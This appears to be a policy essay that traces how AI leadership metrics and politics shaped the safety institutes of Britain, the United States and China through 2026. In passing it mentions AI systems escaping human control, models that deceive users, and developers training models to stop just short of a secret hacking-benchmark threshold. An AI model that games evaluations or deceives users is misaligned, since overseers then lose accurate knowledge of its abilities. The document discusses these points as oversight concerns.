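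Deadlines don't always have this effect. If the agency knows early that it must adopt something by 2030, it has time to plan its tests and a reason to run them carefully, since a bad failure in 2027 could set the whole programme back. Some pilots also should end. GAO lists "remaining in extended pilot testing" among the risks for countries that deploy AI without a long-term focus, and it is right that a pilot which never leads to a decision wastes money. But a ministry under pressure might not distinguish between an aimless pilot and a safety test that is taking long because the system keeps failing.

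Governments can also raise trust without making AI more trustworthy. An advertising campaign may be cheaper than a testing programme, and would help a government meet its adoption target just as much if the public believed it.

A better metric would count only adoption with some evidence of safety, such as the share of firms that use AI and tested it first. Surveys already ask about related practices. In the Eurobarometer poll reported by EUbusiness, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions. A question about testing would be easy to add. Firms might exaggerate, and a weak test would count as much as a thorough one, but officials would at least have a reason to ask suppliers for test results.

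### Cheap exports and open weights

Market share gives governments some of the same incentives as adoption, but trust could matter more because a foreign rival can take the sale. A government buying AI from abroad may worry about hidden backdoors or losing access in a crisis, and can demand independent tests before it signs. This creates an incentive for security work, which grows if rival suppliers also offer test results.

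Price competition can discourage safety work, but the effect depends on the kind of work. Testing a model before release is a one-off cost. If it costs $5 million and customers use 50 trillion tokens, testing adds 10 cents per million tokens. At 500 trillion tokens it adds only 1 cent, so a company that wins a large market can afford more testing. Monitoring, however, has to run with every request. If it takes 5% of the computing power, it still takes 5% as the market grows, and a company in a price war will be tempted to cut it. Competing on volume therefore puts more pressure on monitoring than on testing before release.

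Open-weight models are the extreme case of low pricing, since anyone can download them for free. A government that counts downloads or worldwide use has reason to encourage its companies to release them, because they spread fast and appeal to countries that don't want to depend on a foreign cloud service. The developer then gives up most of its control. It can't monitor what people do with their copies, and if testers later find a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

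Releasing open-weight models does help safety research, however. Alignment researchers can inspect and retrain these models, and run experiments that the developer of a closed model wouldn't allow. A country that released many models to gain market share would also help these researchers, even if it didn't intend to. Many experiments work on weaker models, so the country wouldn't have to release the most dangerous ones to provide this benefit.

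How a government counts market share therefore affects which risks it encourages. If it counts revenue, a free model adds almost nothing, so its companies have reason to keep their models closed and charge for access, which also lets them monitor use. If it counts downloads, the same free model could be its greatest success. Token counts fall in between, because they reward low prices but leave out use of privately run copies. Counting tokens, as Krishnan prefers, would credit American companies for cheap online services but not for most of the use of any open-weight models they release.

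## Case histories: safety institutions in Britain, the United States and China

A metric can give ministers a reason to fund or neglect safety work, but the order of events is better evidence of whether they act on it. Britain, the United States and China have all changed what they mean by leadership in AI since 2023, and all three now have some kind of safety institution. Most changes to those institutions followed a new AI capability, a security scare or an election. Arguments about leadership seem to have influenced how strict the rules were more than whether the institutions existed.

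### Britain: from leading on safety to leading on growth

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its original purpose was largely competitive, as ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capability in these models and to spread their safe use. At the end of May, several leading AI scientists and company heads warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Two weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Britain should be the home of global AI safety regulation. The taskforce turned to testing frontier models, and in November, at the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute.

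A new capability and public alarm therefore came before the claim to lead on safety. The claim probably still helped, because a government hosting an international safety summit needed something to show there. Sunak took leadership to mean being first and attached no number to it.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would also make the institute independent. In January 2025 the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mostly about growth through computing power, data centres and adoption. One of its 50 recommendations was to keep supporting the institute and expand its research. But by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to create the binding rules, and press reports attributed the delay partly to a wish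 to stay aligned with the US government.

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. It would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Trump had taken office less than four weeks earlier, and Britain and the United States had both just declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. The new name suited both the British government's growth plan and the new US administration, and it is unclear from the timing which mattered more.

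The institute appears to have kept its focus on safety after changing its name. Its research agenda of May 2025 covers criminal misuse, AI systems that might escape human control, alignment, and "control" (ways of preventing a model from doing harm even if its aims turn out to be wrong). The institute launched its fund for alignment research five months after dropping the word "safety", and its budget has grown since. The subjects it gave up, bias and free speech, belong to responsible AI rather than to safety work as defined here.

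The institute tests models before release only because developers let it, so its work depends on arrangements made in other countries.

### The American institute changes hands

The American institute dates from the same week as the British one. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report the results of their safety tests. Two days later, as the Bletchley summit opened, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. The timing suggests some competition with Britain for credit as the leader on safety. If so, rivalry produced a second institute, the most favourable effect of a leadership claim in these histories.

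In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute's parent body, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't provide for publishing the results and didn't include every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In this case the change of government clearly came first, followed by the new idea of leadership and then the new name.

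The compulsory reporting ended, but the institute kept testing models for their usefulness in hacking and weapons work. The July 2025 action plan added comparisons with foreign models. No incident explains that addition, so it is among the better evidence that a leadership goal can change what a safety institution does.

### A 90-day review becomes a 30-day one

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Mythos partly inspired a draft executive order on AI safety, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised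 AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump's explanation that he didn't want to do anything that was "going to get in the way of that lead".

Twelve days later, the president signed a scaled-back version of the draft, Executive Order 14409. According to TechTarget (2026), the draft would have given the government 90 days with new models before their release. The final order allows up to 30 days.

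This is the clearest sign in the three histories that concern for leadership reduced safety work. A new capability led to the order, and the wish to protect the American lead seems to have shortened its waiting period from 90 days to 30. The longer wait could have reduced that lead by up to three months, and the shorter one by up to one month. But Trump named no figure, and the 90 days come from press reports about a draft that the White House never issued. Sacks's other objections to regulation may have mattered as much as the lead did.

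In outline, the process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, works like this:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it and so become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
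3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can fix their defences.

The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners. Some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, place the 30 days before public release, but the public may have to wait longer because the partners get the model first.

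All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create compulsory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not have required licences anyway without a law authorising them.

The order improves on Biden's in one respect, because it uses a benchmark to measure the dangerous ability itself. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers models trained with that much compute, whether or not they are dangerous, and misses dangerous models trained with less. For that reason, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the new approach a sturdier foundation for reviewing models.

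The benchmark covers only hacking, though, so it would miss a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was a mediocre hacker, or one that deceived its users. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The order also relies on existing budgets, so agencies may have had to move staff from other work to do the testing.

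The text doesn't mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, and NIST is only one of the bodies they consult. So other agencies received most of the responsibility for the government's largest commitment to testing before release, while its safety institute struggled to keep a director. One lasted a few days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

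Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. It requires the systems agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability and controllability are close to what alignment researchers work on, so this is another case in which a policy to expand AI use also creates demand for safety work, at least formally.

### The unpublished framework

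Within weeks the administration went beyond inviting developers to volunteer and required Anthropic to suspend access to its model Fable on security grounds. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that such restrictions slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, the government was shaping the industry case by case, without clear rules.

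Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would give no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, but the White House didn't publish it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. If they can't, Britain's institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

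Keeping the benchmark secret prevents contamination and makes it harder for a developer to train a model to stop just short of the threshold. This doesn't justify hiding the rest, such as the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which wouldn't help a company cheat on the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of public criteria for partners. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they don't depend on money from the developers.

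The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published.

Three unnamed people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. An exemption makes sense for market share, because Chinese companies compete hardest in cheap open models and a wait would handicap American ones.

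The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds. It matters only if an open model is capable enough to pass the threshold, and in that case it removes the review from a model that nobody can recall after release. Sacks's objection that other countries won't follow American rules applies here too, but with a review the government would still learn what an American model could do before everyone had a copy.

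Critics with quite different politics concluded that the system was voluntary in name only. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as de facto licensing, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later did the same. The James Madison Institute worries that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

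### Incidents, voters and the September accord

AI agents hacked into outside systems during the summer, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) linked the missing framework to growing concern about such threats. On September 29, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump and the six companies signed their accord on safety controls and audits at a meeting meant to address public fears about AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and each company also promised a board committee to review the results.

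Trump cited the American lead as a reason to go no further. He said that day that the country was "leading by a lot" and that he would never stifle the technology. A week earlier the United States and China had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading". He treated the lead as a reason not to take precautions, whereas in the race models a comfortable lead allows a country to take them.

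Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In December it produced something the action plan never had, a set of dates for safety work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

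| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

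Outsiders can check whether most of these deadlines are met, which is progress. But the deadlines reward hiring an auditor more than getting a good audit. A company can hire an auditor by December 31 and give it very little to do, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

The public institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has meanwhile weakened. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the administration had asked the institute's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money. Either is possible, but while the institute publishes nothing, outsiders will find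 it hard to tell which has happened.

### China: registration first, adoption targets later

China is a useful comparison because the same party has governed throughout, so no election can explain a change of policy. It also regulated AI services before it set a target for their use. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, set up a registry of recommendation algorithms in 2022. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, it published draft rules for generative AI.

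The final rules took effect that August. Before launching a public service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

Officials loosened the rules between the draft and the final version. They exempted systems not offered to the public and added language encouraging innovation. They also required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, whereas the draft had required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. Much as in Washington in 2026, a new capability prompted rules, which officials then softened out of concern for the industry.

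The tests behind registration are unusually precise. Under a technical standard of February 2024, at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The State Council's strategies include no numerical targets for safety, but this standard sets them for companies. However, most of the 31 risks in the standard concern content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A model could pass the tests and still be able to hack a power station. The system therefore produces a lot of evaluation, but much of it serves political control rather than safety.

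The AI Safety Governance Framework has a wider scope. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 as guidance, not law. A year later the committee published a second version with more on loss of human control, open-source models and misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This version came out about three weeks after the State Council set its 70% and 90% targets for devices and agents, so those targets didn't stop the committee from widening its account of the risks.

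China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the Paris summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it mainly represents China in international discussions. The internet regulator, not the network, decides which services may launch. Some members build models as well as studying their risks, which gives them good access to the models but also an interest in the results. Foreign institutes probably prompted the network's creation, since Britain, the United States and several other countries already had them and China had no equivalent body to send to their meetings.

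China, like Britain, has made less progress on a general AI law than on safety institutions. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft law, but the plan for 2025 did not.

### Did events do the work?

The rival explanation is that events and politics changed safety work, and that leadership metrics only supplied arguments for the changes. Comparing the changes shows how much this can explain.

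| Turn | What came shortly before | Change in the idea of leadership | What happened to safety institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | GPT-4 and public warnings | Towards safety, after the warnings | New institute |
| Britain, early 2025 | Changes of government in London and Washington | Towards growth | New name; institute kept, law delayed |
| United States, 2023 | GPT-4; Britain's summit | None obvious | New institute and compulsory reporting |
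| United States, 2025 | Change of government | Towards dominance | New name and comparisons with rivals; reporting ended |
| United States, June 2026 | Mythos | None | Voluntary testing before release |
| United States, September 2026 | Hacking incidents, public fear, coming elections | None | Voluntary audits |
| China, 2023 | ChatGPT | None | Assessment and registration |
| China, 2025 | Foreign institutes and the Paris summit | Towards adoption, after the network appeared | Network and wider guidance |

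The evidence fits the rival explanation well. In no row did a new idea of leadership come first without a new capability, an election or some other event behind it. The two clearest changes of goal, in Britain and the United States in 2025, both followed elections. The United States provides the best evidence, because its government began testing models before release about a year after mocking worries about safety. The models had improved by then, while the government's goal was still to dominate.

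Events explain the form of the response much less well. Mythos can explain why Trump wanted a review of hacking ability, but not why he refused to sign the first draft or why open models were reportedly exempted. All three governments also gave up or weakened binding rules more readily than institutions, as one would expect if they worried about slowing their companies down. Institutes cost these governments little and can even help them compete, whereas laws apply to the companies they are counting on to win. Other possible reasons include Britain's wish to please Washington and the ordinary difficulty of passing laws about a fast-changing technology.

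Arguments sometimes affect policy. If Trump had believed that testing made American models easier to sell abroad, the same concern for leadership could have led to a longer review.

These three cases can't settle the question, because there is no comparison country with the same incidents and elections but a different metric. The eight turns aren't independent either. ChatGPT and GPT-4 affected all three countries at once, and Britain's decisions in 2025 partly followed America's. More capable models also make people more afraid of AI and governments more anxious to lead in it, so the two causes tend to occur together. Finally, all three governments created safety institutions, so the table would miss any country where a target for chips or adoption persuaded the government not to.
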